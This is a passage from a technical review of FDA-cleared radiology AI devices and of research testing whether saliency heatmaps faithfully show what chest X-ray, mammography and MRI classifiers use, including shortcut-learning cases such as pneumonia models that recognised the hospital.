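The triage class has kept growing. In May 2026, the FDA cleared MammoSightAI, which tags a mammogram as "Suspicious" or leaves the tag blank. The evidence was a standalone test on 1,019 mammograms, with an AUROC of 0.963, according to Innolitics' *MammoSightAI* page. Like ContaCT, which was cleared eight years earlier, MammoSightAI falls under the rule against marking the image.

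### Two detection aids that draw boxes

The FDA (2025) cleared ChestView US, from the French company Gleamer, for radiologists and emergency physicians who read chest X-rays. The software draws a box around each suspicious region and labels it as a nodule, a consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air), an abnormality in the centre of the chest, or an abnormality in the pleural space around the lung. The last label covers both pneumothorax (air) and pleural effusion (fluid), so the physician cannot tell from the label alone which one the software has found.

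The line around the box shows how confident the software is. A dotted line means the score passed only the lower of two thresholds, and a solid line means it passed both. For nodules, the lower threshold gives a sensitivity of 82.9% and a specificity of 95.6%. At the higher one, specificity rises to 99.4% but sensitivity falls to 48.2%, so a physician who ignored the dotted boxes would lose the software's help with many patients who have a nodule.

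Gleamer tested the software alone on 3,884 cases, where the AUROC was between 0.922 and 0.973 depending on the finding. It also ran a reader study with 240 cases. Each physician read every case with and without ChestView, at least a month apart so they would not remember the films. With the software, the AUROC for pleural abnormalities rose by 0.127 for emergency physicians and by 0.034 for radiologists. Emergency physicians also gained more than radiologists on the other three findings.

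Lung-CAD, which the FDA (2023) cleared for Imagen Technologies, draws boxes around hyperinflated lungs, which hold too much air. In a standalone test on 5,000 cases, 266 of them (5.3%) positive, its AUROC was 0.964. At the operating threshold, 32.2% of flagged cases had the condition, because so few cases in the test were positive. Imagen also checked the boxes by plotting the share of true regions they found against the number of false boxes per image. In its reader study of 244 cases, physicians' AUROC rose by 0.063 when they used the software.

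### Devices that show a heatmap

The FDA cleared Lunit INSIGHT MMG in November 2021 as a detection and diagnosis aid for mammograms. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG* page reproduces a summary stating that the software places a "visualized map such as heatmap" on suspicious lesions. Each lesion gets a score from 1 to 100, and each breast gets the score of its most suspicious lesion.

The predicate was Transpara, a breast-imaging product that draws outlines. Lunit listed the two displays side by side, and the change from an outline to a heatmap did not prevent a finding of equivalence. Two years later, Lunit used the heatmap product as the predicate for Lunit INSIGHT DBT, its software for three-dimensional mammography, which marks lesions with outlines. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT DBT* page describes a reader study in which 15 radiologists read 258 examinations. Their AUROC rose only from 0.897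 to 0.915, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0498).

Siemens took a similar step with Prostate MR AI, which the FDA cleared in 2025. The software outlines suspicious regions on prostate MRI scans and can also produce a coloured or shaded "suspicion map". Its predicate was again Transpara, although Transpara analyses mammograms. Siemens's comparison table lists the outlines and suspicion map as equivalent to Transpara's marks. The evidence included a reader study in which 12 radiologists assessed 340 cases, according to Innolitics' *Prostate MR AI (VA10A)*. Another prostate product, ProstatID, adds colour overlays to MRI images, according to Innolitics' *ProstatID* page.

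These maps are not necessarily attribution maps, though they may look like Grad-CAM. Lunit's summary describes a deep-learning system that the company trained to detect lesions, but it does not name a method for generating the heatmap. When the Siemens software finds no distinct lesion, it uses the highest value of its internal suspicion map within the prostate as the score for the whole case.

The highest point on this kind of map is the source of the score, so to that extent the map is faithful by design, unlike a heatmap calculated afterwards to explain a classifier. Like any other heatmap, though, it does not show which feature at that point mattered.

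MammoScreen 2.0, a mammography product from the French company Therapixel, does something similar without a heatmap. Innolitics' *MammoScreen 2.0* page quotes the manufacturer's claim of "a high level of interpretability". The claim is based on the scoring method, which gives each breast the highest score among its findings and gives the examination the higher of the two breast scores. A radiologist can therefore trace a high score to a particular spot, but has to work out alone what the software detected there.

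### What the manufacturers tested

Five clearance summaries illustrate what evidence has been enough.

| Device | Shown to the clinician | Standalone AUROC | Reader study | Published test of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG | Heatmap and scores | 0.903 | AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.805 | Location-sensitive scores of 0.781 and 0.792 |
| MammoScreen 2.0 | Marks and scores | 0.79 (2D), 0.84 (3D) | AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.80 (2D) and from 0.79 to 0.83 (3D) | No separate figure |
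| ChestView US | Labelled boxes | 0.922 to 0.973 | AUROC rose by 0.034 to 0.158 | No separate figure |
| Lung-CAD | Labelled boxes | 0.964 | AUROC rose by 0.063 | Share of regions found, against false boxes per image |
| SmartChest | Status text | 0.989 and 0.975 | None | Not applicable |

None of the five summaries reports a test of faithfulness. SmartChest has no map to test, but the other four devices show locations. Manufacturers may have done more testing than they published, because these are public summaries of longer submissions. Five devices are also a small sample. Still, the special controls for detection and diagnosis aids (21 CFR 892.2090) require manufacturers to test the accuracy of any location a device outputs, but do not specifically require a test of faithfulness.

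An ordinary AUROC gives the software credit for a high score on a mammogram with cancer even if the mark is on healthy tissue. The location-sensitive version, LROC, gives credit only if the mark is also in the right place. For Lunit INSIGHT MMG, the result fell from 0.903 to about 0.78 or 0.79 with the two versions of LROC that Lunit used. In some cases, the software was right that the woman had cancer but did not correctly show where. Newer products report this measure too. Innolitics' *DeepHealth ProstateAI* page gives a location-sensitive result of 0.724 for a prostate product from 2026.

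This test is the right one if the radiologist treats the mark as a finding to confirm or reject, but it is not enough if they take a well-placed heatmap as a sign that the software reached its result for the right reasons. A classifier that relied on chest drains, as in the earlier example, could still score well on location.

The special controls address such shortcuts differently, by requiring enough test cases from important subgroups, including those defined by clinically relevant confounders, to estimate the device's performance in each. Reporting sensitivity separately for patients with and without a chest drain would expose the problem more directly than a heatmap could, but someone has to think of the right subgroup first. SmartChest's summary breaks down its test films by sex, type of view, and rural or urban site, and mentions a range of ages and scanner makers, but gives no figures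 for chest drains. Its AUROC of 0.989 could therefore hide a difference like the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in the reproduction of CheXNet.

The reader studies compare the whole device with no device, so they cannot show whether a heatmap contributed anything beyond the score. In Lunit's study, 12 radiologists read 240 mammograms, then reread them with both the heatmap and the scores. Their improvement could have come from either, and perhaps partly from the second look. Separating these effects would require a group that saw the scores without the heatmap. On the same mammograms, the software alone had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.805 for the radiologists using it, so they did not get the full benefit of its output.

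A new version of a device does not always need a new reader study. Therapixel's reader study of two-dimensional mammograms used MammoScreen 1.0. For version 2.0, the company showed that the software alone performed no worse than before. This is reasonable evidence about accuracy, but it would not show whether radiologists responded differently to a changed display.

### How the result reaches the screen

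Most hospitals store and view images in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS. When a patient has an X-ray, the hospital's system sends a copy to the AI software, which may run in the hospital or in the cloud. The software sends its result back as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The type of file and the viewing software determine what the radiologist sees.

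A triage device needs only an entry in the worklist. SmartChest also adds a small summary image to the patient's files, showing the study's status and how many images the software received and processed. SmartChest took about 2 seconds to process a film on a local server and about 28 seconds in the cloud, so the flag can appear before the radiologist opens the film.

ChestView returns a copy of every image in the study with the boxes drawn on it. The originals stay unmarked and in the same order. The boxes are part of the copy, so a radiologist has to look at the original to judge the film independently. If the software finds nothing, it returns a copy with the text "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" (region of interest) and a list of the findings it checks for. Without the list, a radiologist could take the absence of boxes to mean that the film is normal, when the software had never looked for a broken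 rib, for example.

Lung-CAD instead uses a separate overlay file, which the viewer places over the original X-ray and the physician can switch on or off. Innolitics' *InferRead Lung CT.AI* page describes the same option for a product that marks lung nodules on CT scans. A switch makes it easy to compare the box with the tissue beneath it. This would be especially useful with a heatmap, because the colour can hide the detail the radiologist needs to check.

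Other products keep the result separate from the original image or let the radiologist change it. MammoScreen 2.0 puts its report on a separate screen beside the reading monitors. The Siemens prostate software has no display of its own and sends its results to another program, where the radiologist can confirm, reject or edit each suggested lesion and add others. Its suspicion map is optional, so radiologists may see the map at one hospital but not at another that uses the same product.

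When the physician sees the output also matters. ChestView and Lung-CAD are concurrent aids, so the physician can see the boxes from the start. Lunit INSIGHT MMG is for use after the radiologist has completed a first reading. The radiologist then has an independent opinion to compare with the heatmap, which may reduce automation bias. But unless the viewer hides the result until the first reading is done, a busy radiologist can open it early.

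### Heatmaps outside the United States

The US classes do not apply elsewhere. In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, and the rules classify diagnostic software mainly by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The EU has no equivalent of the American triage rule, so a product that prioritises X-rays may also show where on the image it found something.

The same product can also differ between countries. Sectra's online marketplace listing for *Lunit INSIGHT MMG* describes software with US, European and Canadian authorisation that shows the location of breast cancer with "heatmaps and/or contour maps" and assesses breast density. A Lunit product sheet adds that the US clearance excludes certain features, and refers customers to their local representative for details. Evidence from a US summary may therefore not cover everything that a radiologist in Europe sees. The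 product also changes over time, and 510k Database's *Lunit INSIGHT MMG (v1.1.10)* page records the clearance of an updated version in April 2026.

Heatmaps have a different role in tuberculosis screening. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted software as an alternative to human readers for chest X-ray screening of people aged 15 or over. One widely used product, CAD4TB, returns a score from 0 to 100 and a heatmap. A screening programme chooses a threshold, and people who score above it have a laboratory test. A clinic without a radiologist may have nobody who can judge whether the heatmap highlights a sensible area, so the decision to test is based on the score.

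## Do heatmaps mark the disease, and what the model used?

US rules require manufacturers to test where a device's marks fall, but not whether a heatmap reflects what the model used. Academic researchers have tested both, mostly on classifiers they trained themselves. A heatmap can pass one test and fail the other.

### Scoring location

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a heatmap overlaps with a radiologist's outline. It is the area that both cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means an exact match. A heatmap has no definite edge, so researchers first choose a cut-off and keep only the part above it. Suppose a film is divided into equal cells, and the radiologist outlines a nodule that covers 4 of them, while the heatmap covers 9, including 3 of those 4. Together they cover 10 cells, so the IoU is 3/10, or 0.3. If the heatmap's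 9 cells had included the whole nodule, the IoU would still have been only 4/9, or 0.44, because the other 5 cells lie outside the outline.

The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of the heatmap is inside the outline, and ignores size and shape. The hit rate is the percentage of films with a hit.

Both scores need to be compared with the score expected by chance, which depends on the size of the finding. A random point on the film lands on the 4-cell nodule 4% of the time and on a 25-cell enlarged heart 25% of the time, so a hit rate of 30% would be good for the nodule but barely better than guessing for the heart. Chance overlap also varies with size. Nine random cells have an average IoU of about 0.03 with the nodule, while 25 random cells have an average of nearly 0.15 with the heart.

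Random placement is also an easy baseline to beat, because each disease tends to appear in certain places. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used a harder baseline. They averaged the radiologists' outlines from their training and validation X-rays into a single image and used it as the "heatmap" for every patient. They compared this with eight real methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a map highlights the whole finding and little else across the range of cut-offs.

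For pneumothorax, the fixed picture scored 0.142. Grad-CAM and two other methods did about as well, and four did significantly worse. Only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but colours whole regions instead of single pixels, did better, at 0.224. For pneumonia, the fixed picture scored 0.465, and only XRAI scored higher, at 0.519. The fixed picture contains no information about the individual patient, so most of these heatmaps located disease no better than a guess based on where it usually occurs.

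Networks trained on outlines or boxes scored 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia, significantly higher than any heatmap. Arun and colleagues recommend using such networks whenever the aim is to show location, as devices like ChestView do with their boxes.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

Radiologists also disagree about where a finding begins and ends, so no heatmap can be expected to match one person's outline exactly. The 2022 benchmark CheXlocalize allowed for this by scoring both heatmaps and a second set of radiologists' outlines against reference outlines. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on chest X-rays, and three others drew the second set. Of the seven heatmap methods tested, Grad-CAM was generally the best.

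Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24.0% below that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% below theirs. Results varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM did worst on lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, with overlap 76.2% below the radiologists' and a hit rate 65.9% below. Its overlap was 128.1% higher than theirs for consolidation, and also higher for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. This may be because radiologists find it hard to agree on the edges of these two findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

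The overlap scores excluded films on which the classifier had missed the finding, so they covered only the cases where a heatmap was most likely to score well. The radiologists in the second group also had help, because they knew which findings to outline.

Small findings and those with complicated shapes had the worst maps. In a simple regression, the expected IoU was 0.566 higher for the largest finding than for the smallest, although larger findings also overlap more by chance. It was 0.425 lower for the most elongated finding than for the roundest. The classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmaps' average IoU was 0.163 and they hit the device on only 35.5% of films. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to trace a thin tube, even when the network detects it.

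Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, may do better on small lesions, but the evidence conflicts. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a systematic review, reports that Grad-CAM++ heatmaps overlapped with radiologists' markings by 73% in studies of lung nodules, compared with 41% for standard Grad-CAM. CheXlocalize tested both and found the standard version generally better. Only 10 of the studies in the review, or 8%, had checked their heatmaps with people.

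### Dense and less dense breasts

The CheXlocalize researchers could not tell whether a badly placed map was caused by the heatmap method or the classifier. Jaheen (2026) tried to separate the two on mammograms in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* Dense breast tissue can hide cancers because it looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. If heatmaps are also worse in dense breasts, the women whose images are hardest to read get the least reliable maps.

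The audit covered 1,345 digitised films of breasts with cancer, from 751 patients. Radiologists had outlined the lesions on each film. Jaheen trained three types of convolutional network to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, then made a Grad-CAM map, an integrated gradients map and an occlusion map for each image, using networks trained without that patient's images. In the pointing game, a map scored a hit if its peak was within 5 millimetres of the lesion.

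A second score, the energy lift, compares how strongly the map colours the lesion with how strongly it colours the rest of the breast:

λ = log₂ [ (E / lesion area) ÷ ((1 − E) / remaining breast area) ]

E is the share of the map's total that falls on the lesion. The full formula has a small correction for maps that put nothing on the lesion. An evenly coloured map scores 0 bits whatever the lesion's size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of E to the lesion's share of the breast. For example, the median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast, so a map that put 2.6% of its total there would colour the lesion about twice as strongly as the rest and score about 1 bit. Small lesions can still reach higher maximum scores, so Jaheen also adjusted for lesion size.

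Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of the cancers in less dense breasts but 44% in dense ones. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so differences in the chance hit rate do not explain the gap. The table shows the results for dense breasts minus those for less dense breasts, so a negative number means the maps were worse for dense breasts.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted | Energy lift in bits, unadjusted | Energy lift in bits, adjusted |
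|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

The adjusted figures compare similar cancers in similar breasts. The type of lesion mattered most. Calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and heatmaps scored 1.81 bits lower on them than on solid masses. After adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap in energy lift, and most of that gap came from one of the three networks. The gap fell to −0.24 bits and was no longer significant when Jaheen allowed the adjustment to differ between methods. The adjusted gaps in hits were also not significant after correction for the number of tests.

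The adjusted comparison may not be the fair one. If dense tissue hides masses but leaves calcifications visible, density is one reason so many cancers found in dense breasts are calcifications, and the adjustment removes part of density's effect. The unadjusted gap is also the one patients experience.

To look for the cause, Jaheen filled in the lesion using the surrounding tissue and measured how far the classifier's score fell, compared with filling in same-shaped areas elsewhere in the breast. The difference was smaller in dense breasts, so the classifiers relied less on the lesion there. When random weights replaced the learned ones, the gap between dense and less dense breasts disappeared, which also suggests that it came from what the classifiers had learned. Some of the badly placed maps may therefore have been accurate, because a faithful map should not highlight a lesion that the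 classifier hardly uses.

### Does the map depend on the model?

A faithful heatmap should at least change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and ran them on photographs and simple images, such as handwritten digits.

The first test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for one image. The researchers replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. They then do the same to each earlier layer in turn, until the network has lost everything it learned. At each stage they compare the new map with the original, by eye and with numerical measures of similarity. If the map still looks the same at the end, it cannot have shown what the network had learned.

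The second test randomises the data. The researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can only do this by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the test with CT scans. If diagnoses were assigned to the scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations would reveal nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

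The heatmaps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed in both tests, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. It computes gradients like the simplest methods but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. These pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines and involves no training. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the borders of the lungs, where a radiologist looks for a pneumothorax, so its output could easily pass for a good explanation.

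Other results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, which carries the image into the map. The pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately, but a display that ignores the sign would not show this. Grad-CAM passed, but not clearly on every measure, since on one network its maps stayed about as similar in structure to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did.

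### The same test on X-rays

Arun and colleagues applied the first test to their chest X-ray classifiers. A method passed if randomising the whole network changed a patient's heatmap at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two failed for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, but XRAI, which had located disease best, failed on both. One likely reason is that XRAI takes the shapes of its regions from the image, so they don't depend on the network's weights.

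Training sometimes made no difference to how well the maps located disease, or even made them worse at it. On the pneumonia films, two methods that average maps over noisy copies of the image located the disease better with random network weights than with trained ones. Some of the apparent accuracy of such maps must therefore come from the image or the network's design rather than from anything the network learned about pneumonia.

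Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure, the pneumothorax maps scored between 0.176 and 0.643, depending on the heatmap method. Two networks trained to outline pneumothoraces scored 0.976. The differences between maps are weaker evidence against heatmaps than the randomisation results, because two classifiers can reach similar accuracy by using different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. But a radiologist could still be confused if the heatmap for a familiar film changed after a software update.

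Studies disagree on which heatmap methods pass randomisation tests. Guided backpropagation failed in Adebayo and colleagues' study but passed on both of Arun's datasets. XRAI failed on those datasets, but in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations of Automated AI Musculoskeletal Diagnoses* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) it passed a sensitivity test on musculoskeletal images, along with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and two other methods. No method met all four trustworthiness criteria in that study or in Arun's.

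*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that a method can fail a sanity check because of the test images. In a photograph with one prominent object, even a random network's map may land on that object because there is little else to highlight. The paper's experiments instead combined two objects in one image, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Plain gradients did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. Because the images can affect the result, a pass on photographs of birds is a weak guide to how a method will perform on mammograms.

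### Small changes to the image

No hospital will encounter a model whose weights have all been replaced. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) examined image changes too small to notice easily, using 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MR images. If a heatmap explains a prediction, the two should change together.

The summary card *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. An algorithm alters an image in one of two ways. To test sensitivity, it looks for a small change that shifts the prediction, and the researchers check whether the map shifts too. To test robustness, it looks for a small change that shifts the map, and they check whether the prediction shifts. They measure both shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which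 is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The prediction–saliency correlation is then the ordinary correlation, over many images, between the two sets of shifts:

PSC = correlation(change in prediction, change in map)

A correlation of 1 means that the map changes in strict proportion to the prediction, and 0 means that the two changes have no linear relationship. Of the seven methods, the best on chest X-rays reached 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear relationship accounts for, so even for the best method, that share was only about 6% for sensitivity and 1% for robustness.

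Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its inner workings. They reduced its AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps, so a radiologist could not have seen from the maps that the predictions had become less reliable.

Looking at the X-rays would not have given much warning either. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of chest X-rays to identify the altered images and were right less than 44.8% of the time, while guessing at random between the two images in a pair would be right half the time.

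The results might be better in practice, for two reasons. An algorithm searched for image changes that would alter either the map or the prediction but not both, whereas ordinary X-rays do not differ in ways chosen to do this. A faithful map can also stay the same when the score changes, because software scales each map to its own maximum and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares only how colour is distributed, not its overall strength. This could account for some of the low sensitivity, but it is harder to justify a map that changes when the prediction does not.

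Minor perturbations such as random noise can also change heatmaps, even without malicious intent. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* reports changes of more than 40% in maps from guided backpropagation and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time.

### Why deleting pixels is harder than it sounds

A deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. Software hides patches of the image in order, from the most to the least strongly coloured, and records the model's confidence at each step. The faster confidence falls, the better the map marks what the model used, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order.

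As with occlusion maps, it is hard to decide what should replace the removed parts of the image. A black square on a breast MRI scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall only because the image is unfamiliar.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They then ran deletion tests on 116 scans, using four ways of removing patches. Three replaced each patch with black, white or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, dropped the patch from the transformer's calculations and left the rest of the image unchanged. The table gives the area under the confidence curve (lower is better) for three of the seven heatmap methods and for patches removed in random order.

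| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Blacking out patches at random reduced the model's confidence about as much as blacking them out in the order given by any of the heatmaps. All four values are close to one third, which is what guessing among three classes would give, so the black squares probably disrupted the model wherever they were. With attention masking, the same heatmaps were clearly better than a random order. A researcher who tested Grad-CAM only with black patches would have concluded that it was no better than chance, but would have recommended it after testing it with attention masking.

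The ranking of the methods also changed with the filling. Gradient attention rollout, which combines the attention proportions with gradients for one class, came first with black patches, and Grad-CAM came first with white patches and with the darkest value. They tied under attention masking, but rollout was ahead over the first 30% of patches removed. The differences between the two are small and their confidence intervals overlap, so their order matters less than the choice of filling. HiResCAM did worse than both. This does not contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, which covers a particular type of convolutional network, because this model was a transformer. The model was right on only 57% of the scans, and it is uncertain whether the ranking would hold for a more accurate one.

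The same problem makes *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) hard to interpret. In one of its tests on chest X-rays, software rebuilt each film from the regions that a map ranked highest and recorded the prediction score. A random mask scored 0.683, Grad-CAM 0.594, XRAI 0.610 and a version of integrated gradients 0.735. The researchers had found the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps more focused than the integrated gradients maps. The maps that looked best may have been the least faithful, or partly rebuilt films may be so unlike real ones that the scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. The paper advises caution with this measure.

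A convolutional network cannot skip a patch of an image, so researchers try to fill removed patches with realistic tissue. Jaheen replaced up to 20% of the pixels in each breast with values interpolated from their neighbours. In 94% to 99% of the images, the classifier's score fell further when the most strongly coloured pixels were replaced first than when the least coloured were. The maps therefore contained information about what the classifiers used, although Grad-CAM's peak missed the lesion in roughly half of these cancers.

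### What a pass is worth

The case for heatmaps rests mainly on Grad-CAM. It passed the randomisation tests on photographs, both sets of chest X-rays and musculoskeletal images, and was one of the two strongest methods for breast MRI. The failures of guided backpropagation and XRAI are a reason to check which method a product uses, and to test that method on the kinds of images and network it is intended for, but not to reject every heatmap.

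Passing a randomisation test shows that the map depends on what the model learned. Neither an edge detector nor the fixed picture of where pneumonia usually occurs could pass. But a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. In the earlier example of a network without pooling, Grad-CAM peaked in the wrong cell, yet it could have passed because random weights would have changed that map too.

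Researchers sometimes claim more than this test shows. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion Using Chi-Square Feature Selection* (2026) ran the test on three networks, found that their Grad-CAM maps changed, and concluded that the maps gave "reliable and model-dependent insights" into what drove the predictions. The result supports "model-dependent" but not "reliable". By contrast, *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) treats the test as a minimum requirement and states that its measures are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

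A good location score shows only that the map is plausible. If separate tests show that a method is faithful, a well-placed map is evidence that something in that area influenced the model, but it does not show what that something was.

Heatmaps work best on large findings, where the coarse grid matters less and the classifier has more visual evidence to use. This is useful to developers, because a map that consistently misses an enlarged heart suggests a fault in the model. It helps radiologists less, since they can usually find a large abnormality without help. Small lung nodules and clusters of calcifications are easier to overlook, and the maps did worst on these findings.

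## Have heatmaps exposed models that learned the wrong cue?

Developers can check many heatmaps for signs of a shortcut before releasing a model, and this method has helped researchers identify some shortcuts. In the best-documented case, however, the first sign of trouble was a drop in accuracy at another hospital, and an experiment without heatmaps confirmed the fault.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

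Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reproduced CheXNet to test whether such models work at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai films had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. The model also did much better on the combined films than on those from either source alone, where its AUROC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

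The mixture was easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. A random film with pneumonia therefore probably came from Mount Sinai, and one without it probably came from the NIH. Anyone who could tell the hospitals apart would usually rank such a pair correctly without looking at the lungs. A rule that scored each film only by its hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861.

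Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each film came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. The heatmaps in the paper come from this network, not from the pneumonia model. They divide each film into 49 cells. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of about 36 cells per film were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed especially strongly. On individual films, the heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right.

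The maps therefore identified one cue and suggested that covering the tokens would not solve the problem, because traces of the hospital were almost everywhere. But they could not show that the pneumonia model used any of this information. To test that, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a new model on each group. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

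| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new films from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital a film came from did not help predict pneumonia, the model did equally well on films from its training hospitals and on films from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the model scored higher on films from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the gap was statistically significant in all four groups in which pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals.

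In the same study, the researchers found one cue without a heatmap. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours, so air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

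### Labels, markers and the edge of the film

Zech's blog post from the same year, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, has better evidence for heatmaps because it shows maps of disease classifiers themselves. On one film with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart, which was the correct cue, but also the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker. Technicians bring a portable machine to patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, and many of those patients have advanced heart disease. On a second film, from an ordinary machine, the area around the marker lowered the score.

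The pneumonia maps were worse. The model gave one film a 5% probability of pneumonia, which put it in the top 2.5% of a dataset where 1.2% of films showed the disease. The signs of infection were mostly in the lower right lung, but the model counted two of the most worrying areas there as evidence against pneumonia. It ranked the patient correctly but missed the disease, taking its strongest evidence for pneumonia from the lower edges of the picture.

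Zech's maps kept the negative values, so they showed that the infected lung had lowered the score. A standard Grad-CAM overlay removes those values and would have shown the coloured edges but not this effect.

These maps may also have revealed a problem that a test at another hospital would miss. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for their sickest patients, so a model that treats "portable" as a sign of disease could stay accurate in a new hospital. But it would be of little use to a doctor who ordered the X-ray to find out whether the patient has pneumonia. The maps suggested that the model relied on this cue, but Zech could not confirm this or measure how much it did, because the NIH dataset does not record which X-rays came from portable machines.

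### The COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reached a similar conclusion about COVID-19 models in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Early COVID-19 datasets made such shortcuts easy to learn. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a dataset in which most positive films come from one specialist hospital and carry its name as a watermark, while most negative films come from elsewhere and lack the watermark.

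Brief accounts of shortcut learning in COVID-19 systems support the claim that heatmaps can help identify a shortcut, but not that heatmaps alone would have led anyone to suspect one. The case usually counts as a success for explanations, and *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) credits interpretability methods with showing that some of these systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cite the work of DeGrave and colleagues as evidence that shortcut models can fail when the association they rely on changes, which a test at a new hospital can also reveal. Such accounts leave out whether the suspicious maps or the drop in accuracy came first, and what confirmed the fault.

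### A drain beside the collapsed lung

Film markers and image edges are easy to recognise as wrong cues because they lie outside the lungs. But if a model relies on chest drains, a developer could look at hundreds of heatmaps with colour over the correct lung and notice no problem.

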